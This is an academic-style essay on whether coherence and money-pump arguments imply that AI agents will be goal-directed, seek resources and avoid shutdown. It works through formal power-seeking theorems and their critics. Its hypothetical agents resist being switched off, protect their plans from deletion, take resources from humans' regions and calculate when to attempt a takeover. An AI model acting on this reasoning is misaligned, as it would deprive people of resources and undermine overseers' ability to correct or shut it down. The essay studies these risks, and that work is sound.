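- So the system selects its actions because of their outcomes, across varied circumstances, and is therefore goal-directed.

The premise about wanting more of a resource is new, since nothing like it appears in the steps that lead from unexploitable behavior to goals. It is easy to take for granted because we usually think of being exploited as losing something we wanted. The premise about dominated strategies is also stronger than the claim that the system avoids exploitation. An agent that is as hard to exploit as possible illustrates the difference.

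### An agent that refuses every trade

An agent that has $10 and has committed to refusing all offers keeps its $10 in every money pump. But if somebody offers it $5 for nothing, it refuses that too, and ends with $10 when it could have had $15.

Gustafsson's money pumps expose agents that make the mistake of paying for something they could have kept for free. The refusing agent never does this. It only fails to gain $5, which is a mistake only if it prefers $15 to $10. If it is indifferent between the two amounts, or has no preference either way, taking the $5 wouldn't have been better by its own standard.

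We can't discover what the agent prefers by offering it trades. We would have to give it a choice before it has any holdings to keep, perhaps by letting it choose its opening balance. If it picks $15 over $10, it prefers more money, and its later refusal of a free $5 is a dominated strategy. If it picks at random, the extra $5 was worth nothing to it.

A critic of Thornley complained that examples like this amount to pointing at a rock, which has no preferences and so can't pursue a dominated strategy. That seems fair about which agents are interesting. But the critic also concedes that something can avoid dominated strategies by having very few preferences, so defenders of the argument have to explain why a capable system will have more preferences than a rock.

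Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes avoiding losses from taking gains in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which he based on real conversations. Suppose someone offers you a pepper for a mushroom, and also offers you two mushrooms for a pepper. If you accept both trades, you end up with an extra mushroom. If you reject both, you lose nothing, but you miss a free mushroom. In the dialogue, Soares concedes that "you can't pump money out" isn't enough to give a system a utility function, and that he has sometimes treated avoiding losses and taking gains as the same condition.

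Markets can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a market made up of Alice and Bob is offered a deal in which Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. Alice refuses. The next deal would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms from Bob, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers, Bob would have been back where he started, and Alice could have given him one of the peppers. In his side of the dialogue, Wentworth takes this to show that groups of agents don't in general behave like a single agent.

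Soares answers that clever participants would find a way to split the gain because they value the goods, and he expects the same of any AI capable enough to matter. Wentworth replies that nobody will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to make side deals, and Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. Soares is probably right about clever agents that value peppers, but his argument for the second condition assumes that the agents value them.

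### Free gains, threats and upkeep

The refusing agent does much worse in some environments than in a money pump. In each case in the table, the agent has $10, and the table shows what we have to assume about its preferences to call its refusal a mistake.

| Feature of the environment | Example | If it refuses | If it acts | Preference that makes refusal a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free gains | Someone offers $5 for nothing | $10 | $15 | More money over less |
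| Threats | A flood will take the money unless the agent carries it upstairs | $0 | $10 | Keeping its money over losing it |
| Upkeep | Storage costs $1 a day, and a little work each day would pay for it | $0 after ten days | $10 | Having money later over avoiding the work now |
| Good bets | A 99% chance of winning $5 and a 1% chance of losing $5 | $10 | Usually $15, sometimes $5 | More money over less, plus a willingness to weigh chances |

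The flood requires the weakest assumption, which is that the agent wants to keep the ten dollars it has, even if it has no use for a sixteenth or even an eleventh. If such an agent refuses to move, it suffers a certain loss that it could have avoided, which is what exploitability means. An environment with hazards can therefore show that a purely passive policy is exploitable without assuming that the agent wants free gains. This works only if the flood is certain. If it might not come, and carrying the money upstairs costs a cent, then staying put sometimes turns out better and is no longer a dominated strategy.

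When a person makes the threat, whether paying or refusing works better depends on what that person knows and on whether they carry out threats that have failed. If a thief demands $1 and will otherwise take all $10, paying looks better. But a thief who knows that the agent never pays may not threaten it at all, so a policy of refusing can do better than a policy of paying.

Whether an agent loses by neglecting its upkeep depends on how far ahead it looks. A robot that has to recharge itself loses by standing still only if it cares about something that will happen after its battery runs out. The comments on the LessWrong post *Let's look for coherence theorems* include the example of a policy of never investing anything. An agent with this policy never spends energy now to have more later. The policy is coherent because it maximizes a utility function that weights each moment far more heavily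 than the next, but the agent is passive and will run out of energy.

We could repair the refusing agent one exception at a time, so that it accepts gifts, carries its money away from floods and works to pay the storage bill. But if it prefers more money to less and faces no uncertainty, it will need more exceptions than these. Unless it also cares about something it would have to give up to get the extra money, any plan that leaves it with less money than it could have had is a dominated strategy, including a plan to leave an unguarded safe alone. So if we assume enough to rule out passive behavior everywhere, we have nearly assumed the resource-seeking in step 4 of the risk argument.

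### Shah's resource condition

Shah gives an example of the further assumption that coherence arguments need. The assumption is that the agent has no terminal preferences about some resource, meaning it doesn't care about the resource for its own sake, but does care about other things it can affect by spending it.

Robert meets both conditions. He is indifferent to money, and money saves lives. Suppose instead that he also likes funding surgery for its own sake. Then we can't say that moving $50,000 to vaccination would be an improvement by his standards, since it would save four more lives but give him less of something else he wants. An agent that likes a particular pattern of spending strongly enough can waste money, from everyone else's point of view, without ever adopting a dominated strategy.

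Shah has also stated the condition as having no preferences over how the resources are used, which seems closer to what the argument needs. Suppose Robert valued each unspent dollar for its own sake, at a fixed rate. He would stop spending sooner, once another dollar saved too few lives to be worth giving up. But he would still move money between programs until the last dollar did equal good in each, and an observer could still infer a price from his choices. Valuing money in this way therefore doesn't undermine the budget argument, though preferring one way of spending it can undo the argument completely.

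In a later exchange, somebody replied to Shah that a coherence argument can sometimes be enough, depending on what the agent is coherent over. Assuming that an agent's preferences over states of the world satisfy the axioms already specifies what those preferences are about, so we may need nothing further to conclude that it will pursue useful resources. Shah answered that this only moves the assumption to the start. He split the argument into two steps, from an unknown premise to coherence over states, and from coherence over states to the pursuit of resources. He had objected to the first step, and the reply addressed the second. He also thought they were now mostly debating the word "assumption".

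Anyone who wants to predict a machine's behavior can derive a good deal from the assumption that it is coherent over states. But seeing the machine avoid money pumps isn't enough to justify that assumption.

The defender who raised the bacterium example admits that the existence of a suitable resource isn't part of the theorems. He thinks there is strong reason to expect one, at least for agents with a large effect on the world, because resources are useful for so many goals. He may well be right, but the risk argument was supposed to derive goals from coherence, and then the pursuit of resources from goals. If we accept the premise about resources because they are useful for most goals, the reply relies on step 4 to support step 3.

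### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and David Lorell's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) starts from preferences about distant outcomes instead of deriving preferences from exploitation. At each step, the agent sees the whole state of the world, and that state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. A policy may depend on the current state and the time. Only the state at a final time T has value.

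The theorem is that some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, but its policy is to always stay where it is. If that policy is optimal, then A must be at least as good as every other state, because an agent starting in A could have moved to any of them and stayed. The same holds for B, C and the rest, so all the states must have the same value.

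The general proof works backward from the end. Let V(S, t) be the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest available V. Now suppose that in one state the agent can move to A or B and moves to A, while in another state it has the same two options and moves to B. If the policy is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, so

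V(A, t) = V(B, t).

The final state the agent reaches from A must then be exactly as good as the one it reaches from B. Each such reversal ties the values of two final states. If these ties link them all into one group, the policy is optimal only when all the final states have equal value. Otherwise, some unequal assignment of values also makes it optimal.

Suppose an agent starts with an apple, a banana or a cherry, and can either keep it or swap once for one of the other fruits. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible policies. The theorem excludes the six that end with a different fruit for each starting fruit. These include always keeping the starting fruit, and the plan-keeping agent's policy of swapping an apple for a cherry, a banana for an apple and a cherry for a banana, then stopping. No trader can exploit an agent with either policy, but the only ranking of the final fruits that fits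 either one is a three-way tie.

So the theorem doesn't separate exploitable agents from unexploitable ones. Wentworth and Lorell consider it an advantage that their proof involves no trades, adversaries or money pumps, because this answers the objection that nobody will ever try to pump a real machine. But it also means we can't use the theorem to infer that a machine has preferences about final states from the fact that it resists money pumps.

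The other 21 policies pass, and some look arbitrary. For example, an agent that swaps apples for bananas, and bananas and cherries for apples, passes because it might be indifferent between apples and bananas and dislike cherries. With ten options instead of three, there are 10 billion policies, and the theorem excludes only 3.6 million of them, or about one in 2,800. If we require one option to be strictly best, all but ten policies fail. These counts assume that the agent can reach every option from every other, and fewer routes would change them. In this setting, the number of policies the test excludes depends almost entirely on how much indifference we allow.

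The theorem also requires that different routes can lead to the same final state. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* describes an agent that goes to Prize Room A if it came in by the front door and to Prize Room B if it came in by the side door. If only the final room matters, these choices are inconsistent. If the final state includes a record of which door the agent used, the same room counts as two different states and the inconsistency disappears. Another commenter points out that the real world always contains such records in principle, down to the movements of air molecules, but considers this an irrelevant technicality because nobody could measure the difference. He imagines an agent that cares only about what is written in a ledger in 2050. It could do whatever it liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, he would say the agent really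 cares about the path it takes.

The same choice affects committed agents. In this model, an agent has no memory except what the state contains, so the state must include any plan the agent keeps to. Two agents with the same fruit but different plans are therefore in different states, and what looked like a reversal may no longer be one. The theorem excludes the plan-keeping fruit agent only if we decide in advance that the fruit matters and not the memory of the plan.

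One commenter objected that the theorem assumes what it should prove. Coherence theorems usually begin with preferences and prove that a utility function exists, but this one begins with values on outcomes. Wentworth answered that his claim is conditional. He said that anything can be modeled as a utility maximizer, but usually with a function over things close to the system in space and time. He argued that a system that strongly influences distant parts of the world, as it must to make and carry out long-term plans, has to behave approximately as if it were maximizing a utility function over those parts.

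Wentworth's claim seems plausible, and it concerns the systems that people should worry about most. But under this claim, pursuing distant outcomes implies being consistent about them, and step 3 of the risk argument needs the converse. A developer could use the claim to predict that a system known to make long-term plans wouldn't often work against itself, but not to learn from consistency alone whether a system makes such plans.

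Wentworth and Lorell's result extends easily to policies that are only nearly optimal, since a reversal then shows that two values are close rather than equal. It doesn't extend to an agent that is unsure what state it is in, as any real machine nearly always is. Wentworth and Lorell write that this kind of uncertainty destroys the proof, because an agent may then want to use the state to store information for later, and a single value for each earlier state no longer makes sense.

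### An undominated policy that maximizes nothing

The general claim fails under uncertainty. *Let's look for coherence theorems* refutes a precise version of it, the conjecture that any strategy that doesn't maximize expected utility is dominated by some other strategy.

In the post's model, a single player knows the rules and remembers everything, but one fact about the world is hidden, such as how the dice will fall. The player acts on each of infinitely many turns, and the hidden fact and the actions together determine an outcome. The player's preferences over outcomes are transitive, but some pairs of outcomes may not be comparable. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the hidden fact is, and better in at least one case. A strategy maximizes expected utility if, for some probabilities over the possible hidden facts and some utilities that respect the preferences,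 no other strategy has higher expected utility.

The counterexample is a game with a hidden whole number. You may refuse to play, in which case you gain and lose nothing. If you play, you pick a number by counting up, one number per turn, and stopping when you like. You lose if your number is the hidden one and win otherwise. Winning is better than refusing, which is better than losing.

No strategy dominates refusing, because every number you might pick loses in one case. But refusing doesn't maximize expected utility either. Give refusing a utility of 0, winning a utility of b and losing a utility of −a. If you think the chance that n is the hidden number is p_n, then picking n has an expected utility of

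b × (1 − p_n) − a × p_n,

which is positive whenever p_n is less than b/(a + b). Since there are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, some number must be unlikely enough. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, you need only a number with a chance below one in 1,000,001, and at most 1,000,001 numbers can fail that test. So an expected utility maximizer always plays, whatever its probabilities and however much it dislikes losing, and the agent that refuses fits no utility function at all.

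The example depends on the list of numbers being infinite. If the hidden number lies between 1 and 100, an agent that considers each number equally likely, and considers losing at least 99 times as bad as winning is good, maximizes expected utility by refusing. The post's results for restricted cases fit this pattern. The conjecture holds for single-turn games by the complete class theorem, which Wentworth had cited in Yudkowsky's defense. It fails for games that always end but have no fixed limit on their length. The post leaves open whether it holds when there is a fixed limit.

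A similar result holds for finite games if there are enough of them. We could offer the agent the game with 100 numbers, then with 1,000, then with 10,000, and so on. An agent that refuses the 100-number game may just be very afraid of losing. To keep refusing, it has to be ten times as afraid in the next game and a hundred times as afraid in the one after that. No fixed level of fear is enough for every game in the series, so an agent that refuses them all doesn't maximize expected utility. But refusing isn't a dominated strategy in any of the games, because the agent can lose by playing any of them.

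One commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* thought this showed a fault in the definition of domination, since a strategy that refuses every good bet just because it might lose gives up free money, which is surely a kind of failure. The reply in the thread was that calling a bet good already assumes that odds exist and that an agent should weigh outcomes by them, which is what the conjecture was meant to prove. The refusing agent does miss nearly certain gains, but no one can say how close to certain is enough without already accepting expected utility.

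### Making the environment richer

Another participant in the thread suspected that these counterexamples hold only in small artificial games. He conjectured that as environments become more complex, the strategies that no other strategy dominates will cluster around expected utility maximization. In his view, a maximizer will find ways to score more points, and a clever adversary will find a way around any simple defense against money pumps. This is close to the defenders' reply at the start of this section.

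The post's author wasn't convinced, because adding rules that don't affect the result would make a game more complicated without removing the counterexample. It is also unclear what it means for most strategies to maximize utility when there are infinitely many of them, since the answer depends on how we measure the set.

The participant then noticed a more serious difficulty himself. He imagined a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, and ends up alone because she follows Thornley's policy and refuses them all. If she has no preference between being single and being married to any of the later suitors, no other strategy dominates hers, even though she seems to have coped badly with a complicated world. A richer environment gives an agent more chances to do badly, but also more pairs of outcomes that it might be unable to compare. He therefore added the condition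 that the agent's preferences must be simple relative to its world. The revised conjecture is plausible, but it restricts the agent's preferences as well as its surroundings, and nobody in the thread could say how to measure the complexity of either.

No similar restriction applies to the agent that wants only to follow its handbook. A thousand new environments would require a much longer handbook, which could be a large practical obstacle for a real machine. But if its rules are general enough to cover whatever comes up, we can't find an environment in which the agent wastes money by its own standards, because it doesn't mind losing money.

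Testing a system in many environments gives its choices more chances to conflict with one another. The same two options turn up by different routes, on better and worse terms, and a pattern of choices that fits a simple ranking in one environment may not fit any simple ranking across fifty. This makes it much easier to catch a system that claims to save lives and doesn't, and harder to explain a long run of success as luck. But we have to specify what the system is trying to get before any of these observations can count against it, and adding environments doesn't settle that.

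It may be quite reasonable to assume that the machines companies build will want something money can buy, depending on what training and competition reward. Under that assumption, the choice between repair and commitment matters less than it seemed to. The fruit agent has circular tastes in fruit, but it prefers more money to less. It will take a free $5 and carry its savings out of a flood whether or not it ever repairs those tastes, and a commitment that stopped it from doing so would leave it worse off by its own standard.

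## When preferences about outcomes lead to acquiring resources

An agent that prefers more money to less will pick up free money. The risk argument depends on the broader claim that an agent will gather money, energy and computing power even if it does not value them for their own sake, because they help it bring about the outcomes it does care about. Omohundro argued for this informally in 2008. Later writers tried to prove it by assuming that an agent cares about outcomes and working out which choices would best achieve the ones it prefers.

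### Taking from a region one doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources, some produce them, and some are open only to an agent that already has the right resources, which can include technology as well as energy or matter. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states:

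U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n).

It always follows a plan that maximizes this total. It is indifferent to region i if U_i is the same for every state of that region.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in region i. Let u be the best total it can get in the other regions without any resources from region i. Assume it can take resources from region i without any lasting loss, and that with them it could get a total of v in the other regions. If v is strictly greater than u, then every optimal plan takes resources from region i, because a plan that takes none gets at most u in the other regions, and a plan that gets v there is better.

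Their "Bit Universe" is an example. Each region is a row of cells that read 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose its workshop reads 1100, and the region next door, where people live, reads 1111. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the workshop and doesn't care about the people's region. Using only the workshop, it can get at most three 1s (u = 3), by burning one 0 and using the energy to turn the other into a 1. If it burns two of the people's cells instead, it can turn both 0s into 1s and have four (v = 4). Every optimal plan therefore burns at least two of the people's cells.

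Now suppose the agent cares a little about its neighbors' region and values each 1 there at w. By a second theorem, the agent still takes resources if v > u + Δ, where Δ is the largest difference that the state of the region can make to its utility. Here Δ is 4w, so the theorem guarantees that the agent will take something if w is below 1/4. Direct calculation shows that the people are safe only if w is above 1/2, since burning two cells gives 4 + 2w and leaving them alone gives 3 + 4w.

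In that case, they are safe only because they happen to like 1s. If they had preferred a pattern of 0s and 1s, an agent that valued 1s in their region would have burned their 0s for energy or converted them to 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in any region where the agent values 1s.

They use the model to answer people who think powerful machines would ignore us because there is so much more energy elsewhere. An agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt still gains by collecting it on Earth, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. They estimate that an average square meter of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules of biomass. By the same reasoning, the agent trades with people as long as trade yields more resources than force would.

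Nearly everything here depends on v being greater than u. This condition formalizes one of the chess robot's five properties, that more resources would help it. If the workshop already read 1111, the agent would have no reason to touch its neighbors' cells. An agent satisfied with three 1s would also have no reason to touch them, but it would have no reason to avoid doing so, since its standard doesn't count burning the neighbors' cells against an outcome. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also worry that an agent that accepts any good enough result might build a second, more powerful system to pursue the target, since that would be a reliable way to reach it.

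The general theorem is also weaker than the example. It implies only that the agent takes something from the region, which could be as little as one fallen branch from a forest. The agent takes everything only if it keeps finding uses for more. In the model, the agent also knows everything relevant and is outside the world it acts on, which makes it awkward to represent someone switching it off.

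### Counting end states

To apply this condition, we have to know the agent's utility function, which we don't know when forecasting a future machine's behavior. We can instead ask how many utility functions would favor a given choice.

Suppose an agent cares only about which end state it reaches. Going left leads to A, and going right lets it choose among B, C and D. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four states. A gets the highest value in 6 of them, so going right is better in the other 18, or three quarters. If A is the state in which somebody has switched the agent off, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off in those 18 cases.

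*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among finitely many states and receives a reward in each. The main method is to swap rewards between states. If an assignment of rewards makes left the better move, exchanging A's reward with B's makes right the better move. Each assignment that favors left therefore has its own counterpart that favors right, so assignments favoring left can't be a majority. Turner later strengthened the result by counting the available swaps. A's reward can be exchanged with B's, C's or D's, which is enough to show that at least three quarters of the rearrangements favor right or make it equally good.

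Turner and colleagues consider an agent that cares about its average reward in the long run. They prove that most rearrangements of any reward function favor ending up somewhere other than a given end state, as long as there are at least two others. A machine that is off can't get to any other state, so such an agent will tend to avoid being switched off. In their Pac-Man example, going left from one position means meeting a ghost and dying, while other directions keep thousands of end states within reach. Most reward functions favor staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

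They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. Moves that increase power are often, but not always, the best ones. In one of their examples, one road leads to a point from which the agent can reach three end states, and another to a point from which it can reach only two of them. The agent has more power at the first point (3/4) than at the second (2/3). But the first road is the better choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour unless the agent wants the end state that the second road doesn't reach.

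An agent may also be unable to use its options. They describe a state from which three end states are reachable, but two of these each require one exact action out of 10^(10^10). An agent that learns by trial and error will never find those two actions, so in practice it has more power in a state from which it can easily reach only two end states.

"Three quarters of reward assignments" would mean a 75% chance only if every assignment were equally likely, and designers choose rewards for a purpose. If the owner of a delivery robot gives the highest reward to finishing the round and switching off, the number of other possible assignments makes no difference. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The article *instrumental convergence* is instead about what would serve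 "most compactly describable goals", a class that excludes most arbitrary assignments of numbers to states. The swap argument doesn't automatically carry over to these goals, because exchanging two values can turn a simple goal into a complicated one.

Turner has also changed his mind about what the theorems apply to. He now thinks it was a mistake to treat the reward function used in training as the trained system's goal. In his view, the theorems apply to a utility function that a system represents internally and uses to plan. This makes them relevant to fewer systems, but probably the ones the risk argument is about.

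### Counting histories

The agent's preferences can change while its surroundings stay the same. The agent goes left or right, then presses a red or a blue button three times. If it went right, its presses determine whether it reaches B, C or D. If it went left, the buttons are disconnected and it ends up in A. When only end states matter, going right is still better for three quarters of the ways to assign values to those states.

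Suppose instead that the agent's utility function ranks whole histories, including which buttons it pressed. Three presses allow eight sequences after either move, so there are 16 histories. The best one is equally likely to begin with left or right. The agent is just as coherent as before, but we can no longer predict that it will keep its options open.

The objection that any behavior counts as coherent applies here too. Shah's twitching robot maximizes a utility function over histories that include its own actions, and it can do this without working buttons.

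Turner found that the kind of history matters a good deal. In a small version of one of his examples, an agent looks at a picture of four pixels, all set to 0, and flips one pixel at each of four steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning the picture freezes and its later choices have no effect. If it starts with the second pixel, it can keep changing the picture. The table compares these two first moves.

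| What the utility function ranks | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Share of rearrangements that favor surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| The sequence of pictures | 1 | 64 | 98% |
| The sequence of pictures and flips | 64 | 64 | 50% |

Ranking histories doesn't by itself remove the tendency to survive. An agent that cares about the sequence of pictures has more reason to stay alive than one that cares only about the last picture, because dying rules out more possibilities for it. The tendency disappears when the ranking includes the agent's own actions, which it controls completely whether or not they affect anything. It would also disappear if a corner of each picture recorded the agent's last flip.

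The even split assumes that the agent can keep choosing after it dies. This assumption fits a machine that has lost its influence or its money but is still running. A machine without power makes no further choices, so in the button example it would have one history after left and eight after right, and even a random ranking of histories would usually favor right. But a coherent ranking doesn't have to be random, and Shah's construction still gives a utility function for a machine that lets itself be unplugged.

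Turner then extended the count from utility functions to preferences that satisfy the four axioms. He calls these preferences VNM-coherent after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved the representation theorem. If we relabel the outcomes in a coherent ranking of prospects, we get another coherent ranking, whose utility function is the old one with the same relabeling. So the same fraction of relabeled coherent preferences as of relabeled utility functions favors keeping options open. Turner concludes that in settings like these, an agent's coherence is some evidence that it will stay alive and keep its options open. If outcomes include the agent's own actions, its coherence is no evidence of what it will do.

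In the four-state example, coherence is modest evidence that an agent will go right. A coherent agent with randomly assigned values goes right three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for an agent that tosses a coin. The three-quarters figure depends on stipulating that the coherent agent's preferences are about A, B, C and D.

### Gallow's biases

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires. He asks whether instrumental rationality biases an agent toward the things that Nick Bostrom, who developed Omohundro's argument, expected nearly all intelligent agents to pursue. He finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving one's desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources,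 and concludes that these results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

The first bias might arise because a gamble between A and C can't be better than both of them. If the agent can also have A or C outright, the gamble is never the single best choice. The bias toward having more choices later is the pattern in the four-state example.

Gallow and Turner therefore agree about options, but they disagree mainly about whether survival and resources bring more of them. Turner concedes that his theorems don't directly show that money or social influence is useful for most goals, though he expects the formal notion of power to explain why they are. Money usually gives you more choices, but robbing a bank to get it rules out a quiet life. Theorems about having strictly more options don't apply when each choice opens some possibilities and closes others.

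The shutdown case depends on a similar detail. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single end state, but the world goes on after somebody switches off a machine, and other people decide what happens in it. A machine with random desires about the world might like what they would do. Staying on is clearly better for the machine only if it could then satisfy those desires much better than they would.

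### Tarsney on ranking options by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to David Thorstad, another philosophical critic. He grants that earlier theorems rest on narrow assumptions. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume a world divided into separate regions, each with its own rules about resources. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees and allows any utility function over final outcomes. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he supposes that its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that favors no outcome over another and rules out no function.

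Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may not be much use for prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between getting B for certain and tossing a coin between A and C. Its best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and the one in between is worth m. The agent takes B if B is the best outcome and tosses the coin if B is the worst. If B is in the middle, it takes B when m is above 1/2 and tosses the coin when m is below 1/2. So across all the ways of assigning these values to A, B and C, the agent takes B in two thirds of cases if m is above 1/2, but in only one third if m is below. We therefore can't tell from the options alone which is more useful to an agent with unknown goals.

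He finds the prediction more informative when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Suppose there are a hundred outcomes, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the agent can either accept B or try to take over. The attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding, in which case the agent gets its favorite outcome. If it fails, the agent gets one of the hundred at random. The attempt is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, so B is better only if it is one of the agent's top three outcomes. For 97% of the rearrangements, the agent should try to take over. If the attempt had only a 10% chance of succeeding, it would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and B would be better for 45% of the rearrangements.

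This seems to be the most important qualification to the argument. A weak system's incentives to seek power depend heavily on its particular preferences, so people who study weak systems may reasonably see no general tendency. The tendency becomes easier to predict as a system approaches the point where a mistake would be hardest to correct. Tarsney says the risk argument also requires that it be hard to be confident that training has removed the tendency, and that a very capable system that values power would endanger humanity. He doesn't claim that the tendency makes catastrophe likely, and he isn't sure how much weight the argument deserves overall.

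### Thorstad on what an agent would sacrifice

Thorstad criticized the formal results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* and developed his own objection further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three claims that people tend to conflate. Even if power would help most agents achieve their goals, it is a further claim that most agents would pursue it. The risk argument needs a third, stronger claim, that they would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

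Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, and he isn't willing to give them up for a large gain. Slightly wrong values aren't enough to make an agent seize resources either. A machine that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no obvious reason to take over the world.

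In the Bit Universe, this objection is about the size of w. An agent leaves its neighbors alone if it cares about them enough relative to what it could gain from their cells. The theorems cover an agent's scruples, because a utility function includes everything the agent cares about, but they don't establish how strong those scruples are. Thorstad is right that someone has to argue that the scruples will be weak or that the potential gains will outweigh them, and that the usefulness of power doesn't establish either claim.

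A comment under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* argues similarly, from the opposing side, that an agent that cares about the future will have reason to seek power, at least if nothing else it cares about overrides that reason. Thorstad would probably accept this, and would ask why we should expect nothing to override it. The four-state count doesn't help answer that question. An agent with randomly assigned values would rarely have strong, well-aimed concern for people, but nobody plans to assign values at random.

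Even the step from power-seeking to harm has only informal support. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when policies that seek power tend to take it away from other agents. Their agent is alone in its environment, and an agent can keep its own options open without reducing anyone else's. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the agent's neighbors do lose something, because they need the same cells as the agent.

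### Repaired and committed agents

These results are about agents that maximize expected utility. Tarsney explains that such an agent has a fixed ranking of the situations it could move into, and its past choices don't affect this ranking. He assumes this as a standard idealization, and is skeptical of the argument that exploitation would force agents to satisfy it.

A repaired agent has consistent preferences. If those preferences are about outcomes, and more resources would allow better outcomes, the agent has a reason to acquire resources. It doesn't have this reason if its preferences are only about whether it follows its handbook.

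A committed agent's past choices affect what it does next, so the theorems don't apply to it directly, but they can still apply while it carries out a plan. Suppose the fruit agent still has its circular preferences, but has committed itself to having a banana at the end of the year by whatever means work. We can give that outcome a value of 1 and every other outcome a value of 0. If a spare key to the cellar would raise its chance of success from 90% to 99%, it has a reason to get the key. This is true even though it would take an apple over the banana if offered the choice outside the plan.

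The four-state example works much the same way. Suppose a committed agent has circular preferences over A, B, C and D, so it has no favorite and picks one at random to aim for. It will go right three quarters of the time, as would a coherent agent with randomly assigned values. If it instead tosses a coin between left and right, it will go right only half the time. So the tendency to keep options open comes from choosing a destination first and then a route, which an agent can do without consistent preferences.

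An agent that pursues an outcome also has a reason to protect whatever guides its choices. A repaired agent has a reason to protect its utility function, since a successor with different preferences would bring about different results. This is Gallow's bias toward preserving desires. A committed agent is guided by its plan, so the fruit agent might let an operator adjust its taste in fruit, which wouldn't change what it does, but still resist an attempt to delete the plan. If someone deleted it, the agent would be open to money pumps again until it adopted another.

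This reason to resist has to come from the plan, because the agent's present preferences may favor dropping the plan. A plan to bring about an outcome by whatever means work includes dealing with threats to the plan itself. But if the plan is only a list of trades, an agent that carries it out by resolve alone could follow the list faithfully without trying to stop someone from erasing it.

A rule against reversing trades is narrower still. Like the agent that refuses every trade, an agent following this rule needs no resources to comply, and being switched off wouldn't make it break the rule. The rule would become dangerous only if the agent treated it as a result to bring about in the world, for instance by trying to make sure that nobody ever reverses a trade.

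| Agent | Reason to gather resources | What it has reason to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, with preferences about outcomes | Yes, if they allow a better outcome | Its preferences and its ability to act |
| Repaired, with preferences only about following its handbook | Only if the handbook calls for them | Only what the handbook tells it to protect |
| Committed to bringing about an outcome | Yes, if they make success more likely | The plan and its ability to act |
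| Committed only to not reversing trades | None from the rule | Nothing because of the rule |

An agent with the rule in the last row may still be harmful, because it may also prefer more money to less or want to influence distant events. The rule only stops it from going around in circles. Thornley's policy for agents with gaps in their preferences similarly keeps them from wasting what they have, but doesn't determine how much more they will try to get.

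### What a plan covers and how long it lasts

Gathering resources takes time, so it helps an agent only if its plan lasts long enough to make up for the delay. Suppose a machine makes one part a day. It could spend ten days making nothing while it builds a second machine, after which the two would make two parts a day. Over T days, building gives the agent 2(T − 10) parts instead of T, which is more only if T is greater than 20. An agent with a two-week plan will therefore just make parts, while one with a one-year plan will build the second machine, because that gives it 710 parts instead of 365, and will probably then consider a third. For the same reason, an agent has nothing to gain from resisting a shutdown that will happen after its plan ends.

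Turner and colleagues give a formal counterpart to this. In their main example, each move leads to a single intermediate state, with further states after it. If the rewards are random, an agent that cares only about the next state is equally likely to prefer either move, no matter how many end states each can lead to. The agent tends to choose the move that leads to more options only if it gives some weight to later states.

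Limiting the means a plan can use makes it safer in a way that narrowing its aim does not. The agent in the Bit Universe burns its neighbors' cells because it cares only about four cells in its own workshop. If it had committed to using only energy from that workshop, it would have finished with three 1s and left the neighboring region alone.

Keeping that commitment would mean giving up a 1 that the agent wants, so the agent would have to act against its present preferences every time it passed its neighbors' cells. A committed agent can do this by definition, but a repaired agent would do it only if its utility function gave enough weight to where its energy came from. So a designer might find commitment more useful than repair for keeping a system within limits. But an agent that chose its own plan based only on the number of 1s would have no reason to include the limit.

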